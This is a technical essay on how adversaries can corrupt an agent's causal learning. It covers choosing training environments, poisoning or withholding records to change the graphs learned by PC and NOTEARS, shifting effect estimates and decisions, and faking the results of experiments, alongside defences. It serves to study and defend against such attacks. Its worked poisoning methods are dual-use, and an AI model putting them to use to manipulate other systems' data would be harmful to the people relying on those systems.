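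Arjovsky and colleagues show that a predictor that is invariant across all permissible environments uses only the target's direct causes. A permissible environment may change anything except the expected value of the target given its causes, so the result does not cover the blocked valve. A more immediate problem is that the agent never sees all permissible environments. In the two boiler environments that differ only in fuel, X1 and the average (X1 + X2)/2 are both invariant predictors. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables shared by every set that passes its test, which leaves X1, while invariant risk minimization picks the invariant predictor with the smallest loss, which is the average.

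### When the adversary chooses the environments

A variable's relationship to its direct causes stays constant across environments, but other relationships can stay constant too, as *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) points out. Any test for invariance also covers only the observed environments, and an adversary who influences those can make a misleading correlation look constant.

The least conspicuous attack is to withhold data. If the adversary removes the records from every day on which the gauge was faulty, nothing in the remaining data distinguishes the gauge from a cause, so invariant risk minimization uses the gauge to make predictions. If the adversary later adds 4 to the gauge reading, the agent's error is 4.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

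In the digit experiment, an adversary can defeat the method without changing any image or label, by shuffling the images between the two equally large training environments. Colour then agrees with the label in 85 per cent of cases in both environments, while the digit agrees with the label in only 75 per cent. Because colour is now both invariant and more accurate than the digit, the method has no basis for rejecting it.

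An adversary can also add noise. Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with the same structure as the boiler, in which the variance of N₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while N₂ keeps a variance of 1. The best weight on X2 is the variance of N₁ divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. The agent can tell that X2 is unreliable from this small difference. If the adversary makes the gauge noisier in the second environment, so that N₂ has a variance of 2, the weight there becomes 20/22, the same as in the first. The agent would then rely on the gauge for about 91 per cent of its estimate.

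Invariant causal prediction is harder to fool, but an adversary can still do it by choosing which environment each boiler record belongs to. Suppose the adversary puts all records with a positive gauge reading in one environment and the rest in the other. Given the gauge reading, the pressure is independent of the environment, so {X2} passes the test, as does {X1, X2}. The pressure tends to be higher in the environment with the high readings, both overall and at any given fuel flow, so the empty set and {X1} fail. X2 is the only variable in both passing sets, so the procedure reports that the gauge controls the pressure, with as much confidence as the sample size allows, even though every record is true. Peters and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the division into environments not depend on the target or on anything the target affects, but an agent that receives its data already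 divided can't check this from the data alone.

These attacks are calculations on small examples, not measurements on working systems, but they suggest that the labels that identify each record's source need as much protection as the records themselves.

Peters and colleagues also describe an extension that works as a defence, although they designed it for accidental interventions on the target. The agent assumes that at most V environments are bad, without knowing which. A set of variables passes if the target's relation to it is the same in all but V environments. With ten hospitals and V = 2, any eight that agree are enough. If the adversary has disturbed the target in only two hospitals, the direct causes still pass, so the bound on false reports still holds. More wrong sets also pass, so fewer variables are common to all the passing sets. An adversary within the limit can therefore make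 the procedure report nothing, but can't make it report a false cause more often than α allows. The defence needs many environments, since with two environments and V = 1 every set passes. It also fails against an adversary who sorts the records of all environments at once.

### How many environments are enough

If no adversary has manipulated the environments, adding more of them should expose more misleading features. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments the method needs. In their model, each label is +1 or −1 and comes with two kinds of features. Invariant features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of the dₑ environmental features to the label varies between environments. The agent sees a mixture of all these features and has unlimited data from each of E environments.

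For linear mixtures, the method finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features if E is greater than dₑ, except in degenerate cases. If E is dₑ or less and the environments are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint with a lower loss than the invariant predictor, so the method favors it.

A case with two environmental features, A and B, shows why. Both have noise with variance 1. In the first environment, A averages 2 times the label and B averages 1 times the label. In the second, these averages are swapped. Each feature is unstable, but A + B averages 3 times the label in both environments, and a predictor based on this sum is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the one invariant feature averages 1 times the label with the same noise, a predictor based on it is right only 84 per cent of the time. If an adversary later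 reverses the signs of A and B, the predictor based on the sum is right about 2 per cent of the time.

A third environment can fix this. If A and B both average 1 times the label there, A + B averages 2 instead of 3, and no other weighted sum of A and B is stable across all three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues exclude, as degenerate, coincidences that keep such a sum stable. But an adversary who supplies the third environment can arrange one by making both features average 1.5 times the label, which keeps A + B at 3.

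Real images or texts probably have far more environmental features than there are environments to train on. Arjovsky and colleagues had already found that the number of environments sufficient for their method grows with the size of the input, although two were enough in their digit experiment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) use a different algorithm, which trains a joint predictor as a game in which each part is adjusted to reduce the loss in one environment. They prove that the game's stable outcomes are the predictors that satisfy the original constraint, so this algorithm does not rule out the false ones either.

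The nonlinear result is worse, because extra environments no longer help unless they come close to covering everything the agent might meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments but uses all features everywhere else, as ordinary training would. Its penalty is almost the same as if it used only invariant features everywhere, because almost no training data lie outside the region where it does so. With 1,000 environmental features, the share of training examples outside that region can be smaller than one in 30 trillion. In a new environment far enough from all the training ones, the predictor behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly every input, and if the correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97 per cent of the time.

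The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training usually finds it. The risk may be remote for an honest learner, but it matters more if someone else supplies the predictor, because no test on the training environments would distinguish the constructed predictor from a sound one.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Early comparisons were discouraging. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which carefully tuned ordinary training beat many methods designed for new environments on image benchmarks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) still concluded from the earlier literature that no current algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

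Recent results are more mixed. *RMBRec* (2026) tested three versions of the invariance penalty in a recommender system that treats different kinds of user behaviour as environments, and all three substantially beat the same system without a penalty. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), the benefit of invariant risk minimization depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is, which limits its advantage in practice. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, note that researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images or tables and had not adapted them to fine-tuning language models that generate text. This gap is serious because many current agents are built on such models.

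Some tests also supply the variation the method needs. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies text classification, builds training environments in which the misleading correlations differ in strength. This fairly tests whether the method can exploit such differences, but an adversary would try to remove them.

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent test, which applied anchor regression and a version based on decision trees to real hospital data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases on three continents. The database served as the anchor, and the models predicted kidney and circulatory problems in databases they had not trained on. When they predicted creatinine, a marker of kidney function, the squared error fell by about 1 to 3 per cent for some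 databases and hardly at all for others. Even so, for several databases, a hospital training only on its own patients would have needed about twice as many of them to achieve the same improvement. The methods also helped when the anchor violated the theory's assumptions, for example when it consisted of diagnosis codes that doctors assign at the end of a stay.

Choosing γ was difficult. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and kept the value that gave the best predictions on it, usually between 1 and 4. Values in this range were reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the most dissimilar ones. An adversary worsens this problem, because past differences between hospitals are a poor guide to how far somebody will push a variable on purpose. If the adversary can also make the training environments look alike, the same procedure will choose a γ near 1,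 which makes the method nearly the same as ordinary regression.

In the most dissimilar database, from a children's hospital in China, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients performed as well as the models trained on the large external databases. A little data from the new environment can therefore be more useful than a method designed to work without it. But with so few patients, an adversary could corrupt 5 per cent of the records by falsifying fewer than five.

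## Poisoning the records from which a causal graph is learned

An agent can predict well without a causal graph by using features that stay constant, but to plan, it has to know which other variables will change when it changes one of them. Most agents would learn the graph from records that somebody else collected, so anyone who can add, edit or withhold records may be able to change the graph's arrows. How many records this takes depends on how the learning algorithm infers arrows from data.

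### How one false test result spreads

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, builds a graph from independence tests:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first among all records and then among records that share the same value of one other variable, then of two, and so on. If a test finds independence, remove the link and note which variables the test held fixed.
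3. Look for every chain of links A – B – C in which A and C have no link of their own. If the test that separated A and C did not hold B fixed, B must be a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
4. Direct a remaining link if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a loop.

Each step relies on the ones before it, so a single wrong test can produce wrong arrows between variables that the adversary never altered. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, all effects are linear, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.3, so A and C have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 1,000 records, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level detects correlations above about 0.06. An adversary who weakens the correlation between A and C to 0.05 makes PC remove their link without holding B fixed. Step 3 then gives A → B ← C. The arrow between B and C is now reversed, although their correlation has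 not changed, so an agent that relies on this graph will not try to change C by changing B.

Inventing a dependence can do even more damage. If the true graph is A → B ← C with a further arrow B → D, PC can find all three arrows from clean data, because the collider at B determines the direction of two of them and step 4 determines the third. If an adversary corrupts one test result so that A and C look dependent, PC keeps a false link between them. B then no longer qualifies as a collider, so PC cannot direct any of the links.

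### Attacks with a handful of records

The first published attacks on causal discovery, in 2018, targeted the PC algorithm. The attackers simulated 10,000 records from the Chest Clinic network, a textbook model of lung diseases, their causes and their symptoms, and counted how many false records it took to change the learned graph. Three were enough to link two variables that were unlinked in the graph learned from clean data. Eight linked tuberculosis to lung cancer, which destroyed a collider, and thirteen linked bronchitis to lung cancer.

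The numbers are so small because the events are rare. PC often uses a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over all combinations of values. For two yes-or-no variables, a total above 3.84 counts as a link. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 100 of 10,000 patients, and one patient has both, as expected by chance. An adversary adds three records of patients with both conditions. The observed count rises to 4 while the expected count is still only about 1.06, so this one combination adds about 8 to the total. Statisticians usually distrust the test when an expected count is below 5. Skipping the test in such cases would block this attack, but it would leave links between rare conditions undecided.

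The number of false records an attack needs depends heavily on what they contain. The attackers could link smoking with breathlessness by adding 74 records of breathless smokers, but they needed 1,701 when the records were of non-smokers who could breathe normally. In another attack, they tried to make the graph show that smoking causes breathlessness but not lung cancer. They deleted the link from smoking to lung cancer by altering 114 records, then added 74 records to link smoking and breathlessness. However, PC drew the new arrow from breathlessness to smoking, so the attackers controlled which variables were linked better than they controlled the directions. Even on clean data, PC had returned a graph that was not equivalent to the true one, so these figures measure damage to a graph that was already partly wrong. They also come from one small simulated network.

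*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* proposes a two-layer detector for attacks on the data from which a Bayesian network is learned. A Bayesian network is a directed graph without loops, together with the probability of each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows into it). The first layer flags any input that changes the learned network. The second looks for slow attacks, in which no single batch does much, by checking whether incoming records conflict with the original network. The paper found the methods effective against both kinds of attack. But both layers use the original network as the standard, so if the adversary poisoned the data before the agent learned that network, the detector will flag the accurate records that would have corrected it. It will also flag a real change in the environment, which is when an agent most needs to update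 its model.

### Reversing an arrow by changing the units

Other algorithms score whole graphs instead of testing pairs of variables. The best known is NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It gives every possible arrow a weight, predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, and looks for the weights with the smallest total squared error, plus a penalty that favours few arrows. To rule out loops, it requires

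h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

where W is the table of weights, W∘W contains their squares and d is the number of variables. The trace adds up the strength of every path that returns to its starting point, so h(W) is zero exactly when there is no loop. Because h is smooth, the algorithm can improve all the weights gradually instead of trying one graph after another.

The boiler from the previous section illustrates a weakness of the squared error. Fuel flow has a variance of 1, and pressure is fuel flow plus independent noise of variance 1, so pressure has a variance of 2. If the arrow runs from fuel to pressure, the total error is the variance of fuel flow plus the error in predicting pressure from it, or 1 + 1 = 2. If the arrow runs the other way, the total is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. NOTEARS selects the direction with the smaller total, which is correct here.

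If an adversary records the fuel flow in a unit one tenth the size, every fuel reading becomes ten times as large and the variance of the readings rises to 100. The true arrow then has a total error of 100 + 1 = 101, and the reversed arrow has 2 + 50 = 52. NOTEARS therefore outputs the reversed arrow, from pressure to fuel flow, even though every reading is correct in its new unit.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, give the general rule for two variables. If ρ is their correlation, the error of A → B minus the error of B → A is

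ρ² · (Var(A) − Var(B))

so the method always draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.)

*Tearing Apart NOTEARS* (Seng, Zečević and colleagues, 2022) turned this rule into a targeted attack. The attacker chooses the graph that NOTEARS should output and rescales the variables so that their variances increase along its arrows. In simulations with three variables and 10,000 samples, the attack worked every time if the attacker could rescale every variable. When the attacker could rescale only some variables, the attack reversed a chain in at most 35 per cent of cases, and never under the strongest penalty on arrows. But an attacker with a copy of the data and the same settings can try different scales, because NOTEARS always returns the same graph for the same input.

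Rescaling doesn't change any correlations, so the attack can reverse arrows but cannot make two independent variables look dependent. When Seng and colleagues turned the chain X1 → X2 → X3 into a collider at X2, NOTEARS also added an arrow between X1 and X3, because those two variables were still correlated and a collider alone would imply that they were independent. A defender who compared the output with simple independence tests would notice some of these attacks, but not the reversal of a whole chain, because the reversed chain is Markov equivalent to the true one.

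### What standardising cures and what it costs

The obvious defence is to standardise the data by dividing each variable by its standard deviation, which makes every variance 1, so the adversary's choice of units no longer matters. In the two-variable case, however, this also removes the information that NOTEARS was using to direct the arrow, because both directions then have the same error, 2 − ρ².

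Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the share of directed paths in a graph that lead from a variable with a smaller variance to one with a larger variance. It averaged more than 0.94 in the simulated data commonly used to compare algorithms, because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own. A crude method did about as well as NOTEARS on such data by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each on those earlier in the order. NOTEARS did far worse after the data were standardised. On a real data set of protein measurements, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so success on the simulated data is weak evidence of success in real applications.

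PC does not need this defence, since independence tests do not depend on units. Standardising also does not protect any method against other changes to the data. If the adversary adds random noise to the fuel readings, the correlation between fuel and pressure falls, and rescaling cannot restore it.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute that varsortability explains the success of these methods. In their example, X3 affects X1 and X2, and X2 affects X1. The variances are 0.5 for X3, 1.125 for X2 and about 1.53 for X1, so they increase along every arrow and varsortability is perfect. But the true graph has a total error of 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, and reversing the arrow between X1 and X2 lowers it to 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.92. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million samples. Ng and colleagues also prove that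 a whole region of parameter values behaves in the same way.

They propose a different explanation, based on the noise in each mechanism. Minimising squared error provably finds the true graph if all the noise terms have nearly the same variance. Standardising can make these variances very different. In simulated graphs with 50 variables and many arrows, it made the largest noise variance about 2,000 times the smallest.

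The dispute matters little to an adversary, because both explanations predict that the attack will work. Measuring the boiler's fuel in smaller units reverses the order of the variances and also raises the ratio of the noise variances from 1 to 100. The counterexample matters more to a defender, because it means that an agent could not trust the graph even if it knew that the variances increased along every arrow. Seng and colleagues conclude that nobody should use NOTEARS with squared error to discover causes, which seems right for any data whose units an adversary can choose.

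### Withholding genuine values

A defender can prevent false and altered records by having each sensor or laboratory sign its data cryptographically. *Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) studies an adversary who passes on only genuine, signed data but withholds some values. Most data sets have gaps, so these gaps may not arouse suspicion. Algorithms that handle incomplete data usually assume that whether a value is missing depends only on values the learner can see. The adversary violates this assumption by choosing what to withhold based on the values themselves.

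The method is rejection sampling, a standard way to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another. Suppose X affects Y, both are 0 or 1 equally often, and they agree in 700 of 1,000 records. The adversary wants them to look independent, which means that they should agree half the time. For each combination of values, it divides the probability it wants by the true probability:

- for agreement, 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71
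- for disagreement, 0.5 ÷ 0.3 = 1.67

It then reveals each record with a probability proportional to this ratio, scaled so that the largest probability is 1. This reveals all 300 disagreements but only 0.71 ÷ 1.67 = 43 per cent of the agreements, which is also 300. X and Y look independent in the remaining 600 records, all of which are genuine. In this example, the share withheld, 40 per cent, equals the correlation between X and Y, so hiding a weak effect requires withholding fewer records than hiding a strong one.

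To delete an arrow into a variable, the adversary needs to withhold values of only that variable and its direct causes, so it can leave most columns of a large data set complete. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that the visible data then look as if they came from the adversary's chosen distribution, provided that the other variables depend on the censored ones as before. A learner that assumes the gaps are harmless and maximises the likelihood of the visible data will score the false model at least as high as any other. The proof assumes unlimited data. For real data sets, Koyuncu and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose which values to withhold, so that the learner would reach the false graph with fewer gaps.

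The table shows how often the targeted arrow disappeared. MissDAG extends methods like NOTEARS to incomplete data, and MissPC does the same for PC. MissDAG's results depend on its starting point, so the table gives ranges. For comparison, the same amount of data was withheld at random.

| Data | Values withheld in the targeted columns | Success against MissDAG (random gaps) | Success against MissPC (random gaps) |
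|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simulated variables, 1,000 records | 40% | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| 6 simulated variables, 50,000 records | 70% | 100% (0–100%) | 5% (0%) |
| 11 protein measurements, 853 records | 51% | 70–95% (15–50%) | 100% (100%) |

The first row is the most convincing, because random gaps never removed the arrow. In the second row, the adversary used rejection sampling and reduced the arrow's strength only from 0.4 to 0.25. MissDAG dropped the arrow because it discarded any weaker than 0.3, but MissPC still detected the effect. Weakening the arrow further would have meant withholding even more than 70 per cent of the two columns. MissPC's result on the protein data is no evidence of the attack's effect, because the arrow also disappeared every time the gaps were random.

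Koyuncu and colleagues leave defences to future work. Signatures could help if every sensor numbered its records and signed the numbers along with the data. A learner could then count the missing records and test whether their values might reverse its conclusion, instead of assuming that they resemble the visible ones.

### A limit on every defence

Better algorithms can defeat particular attacks, but some attacks leave no trace in the data for any algorithm to find. Suppose the genuine records follow a distribution P and an adversary adds false ones until they make up a fraction ε of the total. The learner sees the mixture (1 − ε)P + εN, where the adversary chooses N. If the genuine records had followed another distribution Q, and the adversary had added records from M, the learner would have seen (1 − ε)Q + εM. The two mixtures are identical if

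ε(N − M) = (1 − ε)(Q − P)

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P, added up over the outcomes that are more likely under Q. To hide the difference, N has to fill in this excess, which takes (1 − ε) times the distance. The adversary has only ε to spend, so it can succeed exactly when

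total variation distance ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

Suppose two variables are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ε is 5 per cent. The limit is then 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. If the variables are independent, they agree in 475 of 950 genuine records. An adversary adds 50 records in which they agree, making 525 agreements and 475 disagreements. If the variables are instead linked and agree 55.3 per cent of the time, the 950 genuine records contain 525 agreements and 425 disagreements. The adversary adds 50 disagreements, and the totals are the same as before. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases, so any algorithm will either report a false link in the first or miss the real link in the second.

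Collecting more records does not help if the adversary still controls 5 per cent of them, and with PC it can make things worse. An adversary who controls 1 per cent of the records can create a correlation of about 0.01 between two independent variables. PC would usually miss this with 1,000 records, but with 100,000 it detects correlations as small as 0.006 and draws the false link. If ε, the fraction of records the adversary controls, is known, the learner can report a link only when the correlation is larger than the adversary could have created. This produces fewer false links but leaves genuine weak effects undecided.

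An adversary who can replace genuine records is stronger than one who can only add false ones. Replacing 5 per cent of the records can raise an agreement rate from 50 to 55 per cent or lower one from 60 to 55 per cent. By replacing a fraction ε of the records, the adversary can therefore hide a difference of up to 2ε, almost twice as much as by adding false ones.

Total variation distance also counts every record equally, so it gives little protection to rare groups. If only 4 per cent of patients take a drug, a world in which it cures all of them and a world in which it cures none differ by at most 0.04. That is below the limit of 0.053, so an adversary who controls 5 per cent of the records can hide even a perfect cure.

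### Robust learning when the graph is known

Robust statistics offers a guarantee against the stronger adversary when the learner already knows the graph. *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2018) considers networks of yes-or-no variables with no hidden values. The adversary may inspect all the data and replace a fraction ε of the records. The learner must estimate each variable's probabilities given its parents.

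An adversary can distort ordinary averages by using the same false records to shift many probabilities slightly. Each shift may be no larger than ε, but Cheng and Lin (2021) note in *Robust Learning of Fixed-Structure Bayesian Networks in Nearly-Linear Time* that most simple remedies, such as taking medians, can leave a combined error proportional to ε√d for d variables. With ε at 5 per cent and 100 variables, ε√d is 0.5, where the maximum error is 1.

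Cheng and colleagues exploit the fact that false records have to resemble each other to do so much damage. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It turns each record into a list with one entry for every probability in the network. If a record contains no information about some probability, the algorithm fills in the current estimate.
2. It calculates how the entries vary together. In genuine data from the known graph, different entries are nearly uncorrelated.
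3. If there is a strong joint pattern, it scores each record by how far the record lies in that direction and discards the extreme ones. The proof shows that this removes more false records than genuine ones.
4. It repeats these steps until no strong pattern remains, and then uses the ordinary averages.

The total variation distance between the learned and the true network is then, apart from a constant factor, at most

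ε√ln(1/ε) / (r · b)

where r is the probability of the rarest combination of parent values, and b is the distance of the most extreme conditional probability from 0 or 1. The number of variables does not appear in the formula, and the dependence on ε is nearly the best possible. As Cheng and Lin point out, an error of about ε is unavoidable even for a single variable, since an adversary can always shift the frequency of a coin's heads by that much. Their own algorithm achieves a similar guarantee in almost the time it takes to read the data.

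The formula's guarantee is weaker when corruption is moderate. If r is 0.25 and b is 0.4, it gives 0.03 when ε is 0.1 per cent, but 0.87 when ε is 5 per cent, which excludes almost nothing. The algorithm did better than this when Cheng and colleagues tested it on a million records from ALARM, a medical monitoring network, with between 5 and 40 per cent of the records corrupted. Its error grew only gradually and stayed below that of the ordinary averages, even though ALARM violates the theorem's assumption about extreme probabilities. But the false records came from a different, randomly generated network, not from an adversary trying to get past the filter.

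Cheng and colleagues leave open the case where the graph is unknown. No algorithm for that case can tell whether an arrow exists if removing it would change the distribution by less than the contamination limit. Learning the graph is the part of the problem that poisoned records make hardest, and someone who already knows the graph from physics or experiments can skip it.

### From false records to false effects and decisions

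Even with a correct graph, an agent must still estimate effects, and a small error in the overall distribution can cause a large error in those estimates. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) examines a widely used estimator that combines a model of who receives a treatment with a model of the outcome. The estimator is "doubly robust", meaning that it gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. To correct for unequal chances of treatment, it gives more weight to people who received a treatment that is rare among people like them. Someone who had a 2 per cent chance of treatment and received it has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50. If that person's outcome is 2 kg lower than the model predicted, the record counts as −100 kg. In a study of about 1,600 people, 16 such records would lower the estimated average effect by about 1 kg.

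Kim's audit calculates how far an adversary could shift the estimate by adding records. The analyst lists plausible false records and sets limits on how many can come from one person, hospital or network. If the two fitted models stay fixed, the algorithm ranks the records by how far each would move the estimate and adds them in that order, skipping any that would exceed a limit. Kim proves that this procedure finds the worst case when the limits are nested, as with contributors inside hospitals. In practice an analyst would refit the models after adding data, so Kim also reran the analysis with the chosen records.

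In a study of 1,566 people, giving up smoking raised body weight by an estimated 3.40 kg. An adversary who added 16 records, about 1 per cent, could lower this estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg. With 5 per cent, the adversary could reduce the estimate to about 0.04 kg. Random plausible records had almost no effect in Kim's simulations, so a test with random errors would have missed the problem. The estimator's double robustness did not help either, because it protects against a wrong model and not against someone who selects the data.

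The defences in the audit helped only partly. Limiting the weights to 5 reduced the shift caused by 16 records to between 1.12 and 1.21 kg. In a simulated network of eight hospitals, strict limits on each contributor and hospital reduced the worst case by 60 per cent while the models stayed fixed, but by only 9 per cent once Kim refitted them. Kim also proved an upper bound on the shift that covers refitting. It held in every test but was typically at least 10,000 times the actual shift, which is too loose to be much use in practice.

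An adversary can poison the data just by deleting records. In the clinic's trial from the first section, 200 of 500 patients recovered on treatment 0 and 100 of 500 on treatment 1. If the adversary deletes the records of 126 patients who recovered on treatment 0, that treatment's recovery rate falls to 74 of 374, or 19.8 per cent, and treatment 1 appears better at 20 per cent.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) presents a general method for such attacks on Bayesian models, in which learning produces a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. The attacker gives each record a weight of 0 to delete it, 1 to keep it or 2 to duplicate it. To find the most useful records, the attacker calculates, under the current distribution, how strongly the quantity it wants to change varies with the log-probability that the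 model gives each record. This calculation requires only samples from the model's distribution, but the attacker must know the data and the model.

In earlier attacks of this kind, the attacker had to specify the entire distribution that the victim should end up believing. Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker target only the decision. A Bayesian agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so the attacker only has to make the expected utility of its preferred action exceed that of every other action. In some of their experiments, deleting a handful of records changed the decision. In a simulated regression with 200 records, an attack that ranked the records by influence only once soon stalled, while attacks that updated the ranking after each change continued to improve. A defender who tests robustness with a single ranking may therefore underestimate the danger. Defenders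 can also use the same software to check how few deletions would change a planned action.

### Whether poisoning reveals itself

By contrast, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that effective poisoning is always detectable. Their theorem concerns labelled data, such as images, in which the attacker plants a trigger that later causes a model to make a chosen mistake. If the attack works, the poisoned data must differ statistically from the clean data, and their test can use that difference to detect the attack. On two image data sets, its error rates were close to those of the best existing detector.

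This does not contradict the contamination limit, because the theorem assumes a source that was clean at some earlier time. In the example with 525 agreements and 475 disagreements, an analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether the adversary invented a link or hid one. An analyst who knew from clean records that the true rate was 50 per cent would have a baseline, but 525 agreements in 1,000 records is only 1.6 standard errors above the expected number, which could easily be chance. With 5,250 in 10,000, the gap is five standard errors, so the analyst would know that something had changed, but not whether an adversary or the environment was responsible. The theorem also guarantees only that detection will be better than guessing, which is weak protection if a single missed attack does serious harm.

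Koyuncu and colleagues consider a similar check, in which an auditor compares the learned model with independent data. Their adversary responds by choosing the model closest to the truth among all those without the targeted arrow. A clean reference sample therefore protects strong effects much better than weak ones. An agent that can run experiments could collect such a sample itself, as long as nobody falsifies the results.

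## Corrupting the agent's own experiments

Experiments are the usual way to settle what correlations leave open. For example, an agent that forces a boiler's gauge up and sees no change in the pressure can rule out the gauge as the cause. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020) explain that the set of causal graphs that fit the data tends to shrink as the agent intervenes on new variables, provided it knows which variables each experiment changed. Only the true graph is left once the agent has data from the undisturbed system and has also changed each variable separately. This result assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that every intervention affects everything it could affect.

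All this depends on the agent knowing what it did and what happened next. An adversary can interfere with that knowledge in three ways:

- **Another action takes place than the one on record.** The agent orders a change to the gauge, and the adversary turns up the fuel instead.
- **The action also moves other variables.** The gauge goes up as ordered, but the adversary turns up the fuel at the same time.
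- **The outcome is false.** The experiment goes as planned, and the adversary adds 2 to every pressure in the log.

In each case the agent sees a forced rise in the gauge followed by a rise in pressure. Tossing a coin to decide when to force the gauge does not help, because the adversary acts after the toss.

### An experiment that reverses an arrow

In the earlier boiler example, Y is the pressure and X is the gauge reading, so the true arrow is Y → X. The pressure has mean 0 and variance 2. In undisturbed records, the best estimate of the pressure from the gauge reading is (2/3)X, and the variance of the pressure around that estimate is 2/3.

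The agent sets the gauge to 3 in half of its trials and to 0 in the other half. Without an adversary, the pressure averages 0 in both halves, so the agent correctly rules out X → Y. But if an adversary raises the pressure by 2 whenever the agent sets the gauge to 3, the averages are 2 and 0, and the agent concludes that each unit on the gauge adds two thirds of a unit of pressure. The old records have the same slope, so the experiment seems to confirm them.

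Repeating the experiment will not expose the error while the adversary keeps interfering, because the pressure does rise whenever the agent orders a higher gauge reading. The error becomes harmful once the adversary stops, because the agent then tries to relieve dangerous pressure by forcing the gauge reading down, which leaves the pressure unchanged.

The agent can detect this attack from the variance of the pressure. If the gauge controlled the pressure, the pressure at a given reading would have a variance of 2/3 in both the records and the trials. Because the adversary has only shifted the pressure, its variance in the trials is still 2, and 20 trials at one setting are usually enough to reveal the difference. A more careful adversary controls the pressure completely. Whenever the agent sets the gauge to some value x, this adversary draws the pressure at random from a normal distribution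 with mean (2/3)x and variance 2/3. If the original variables are also normally distributed, the records and trials together look exactly like those of a boiler whose gauge controls its pressure, so no analysis of these two variables can uncover the deception. However, this adversary needs precise control of the pressure and has to know how it normally varies with the gauge, which is much harder than turning up the fuel.

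### Working out what an experiment changed

Geneticists face a version of this problem without an adversary, because gene-editing tools such as CRISPR often cut DNA at unintended sites. In *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019) warn that ignoring these off-target effects leads to wrong conclusions about the causal graph, and they propose inferring the targets from the data.

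Like invariant causal prediction, this approach relies on undisturbed mechanisms staying the same. It compares the experiment with undisturbed records and clears a variable if its distribution given at least one set of other variables is the same in both. Otherwise, it counts the variable as a target. Checking every set would take too long with hundreds of variables, so the algorithm searches over orderings of the variables and improves the graph and the list of targets together.

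In the boiler example, this approach detects the simpler attack. The attack changes the pressure's overall distribution by raising its mean, and it also changes the distribution given the gauge reading, raising the variance from 2/3 to 2. The method therefore counts both variables as targets. An experiment that changes both ends of an arrow does not reveal its direction, so the method leaves the direction open and the agent does not accept a false answer. The careful adversary keeps the pressure's distribution given the gauge reading the same as before, so the method lists only the gauge as a target and reports X → Y.

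The careful attack breaks an assumption called direct I-faithfulness, which requires every variable the experiment targets to look changed whichever other variables the learner takes into account. Squires and colleagues prove that, given this assumption and undisturbed data, an agent can narrow down the graph as far as if it had known the targets. They also show by example that the result can fail without the assumption. In the example, A causes B, A has variance 1, and B is A plus noise with variance 1. The experiment changes B's mechanism to half of A plus noise with variance 1.75. B's variance stays at 2, and only its correlation with A changes, from 0.71 to 0.35. An experiment on A in the reversed graph, B → A, could produce the same data. As with ordinary faithfulness, an adversary can create this coincidence deliberately, here by adjusting how strongly B depends on A and the variance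 of B's noise.

Another approach looks for the random influences that differ between experiments. Yang, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2023), in *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data*, assume that an intervention changes only the distribution of a variable's noise term. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. It trains a neural network on records labelled by environment, and uses what the network learns to recover the noise terms whose distributions changed.
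2. It tests which variables depend on each of these noise terms. Noise that enters at the pressure affects both the pressure and the gauge, while noise that enters at the gauge affects only the gauge.

If there are no hidden common causes, the algorithm identifies the targets uniquely. Otherwise it returns a list that contains all the true targets but may also include variables that weren't targeted. The second step is fast because the number of tests grows only with the square of the number of variables.

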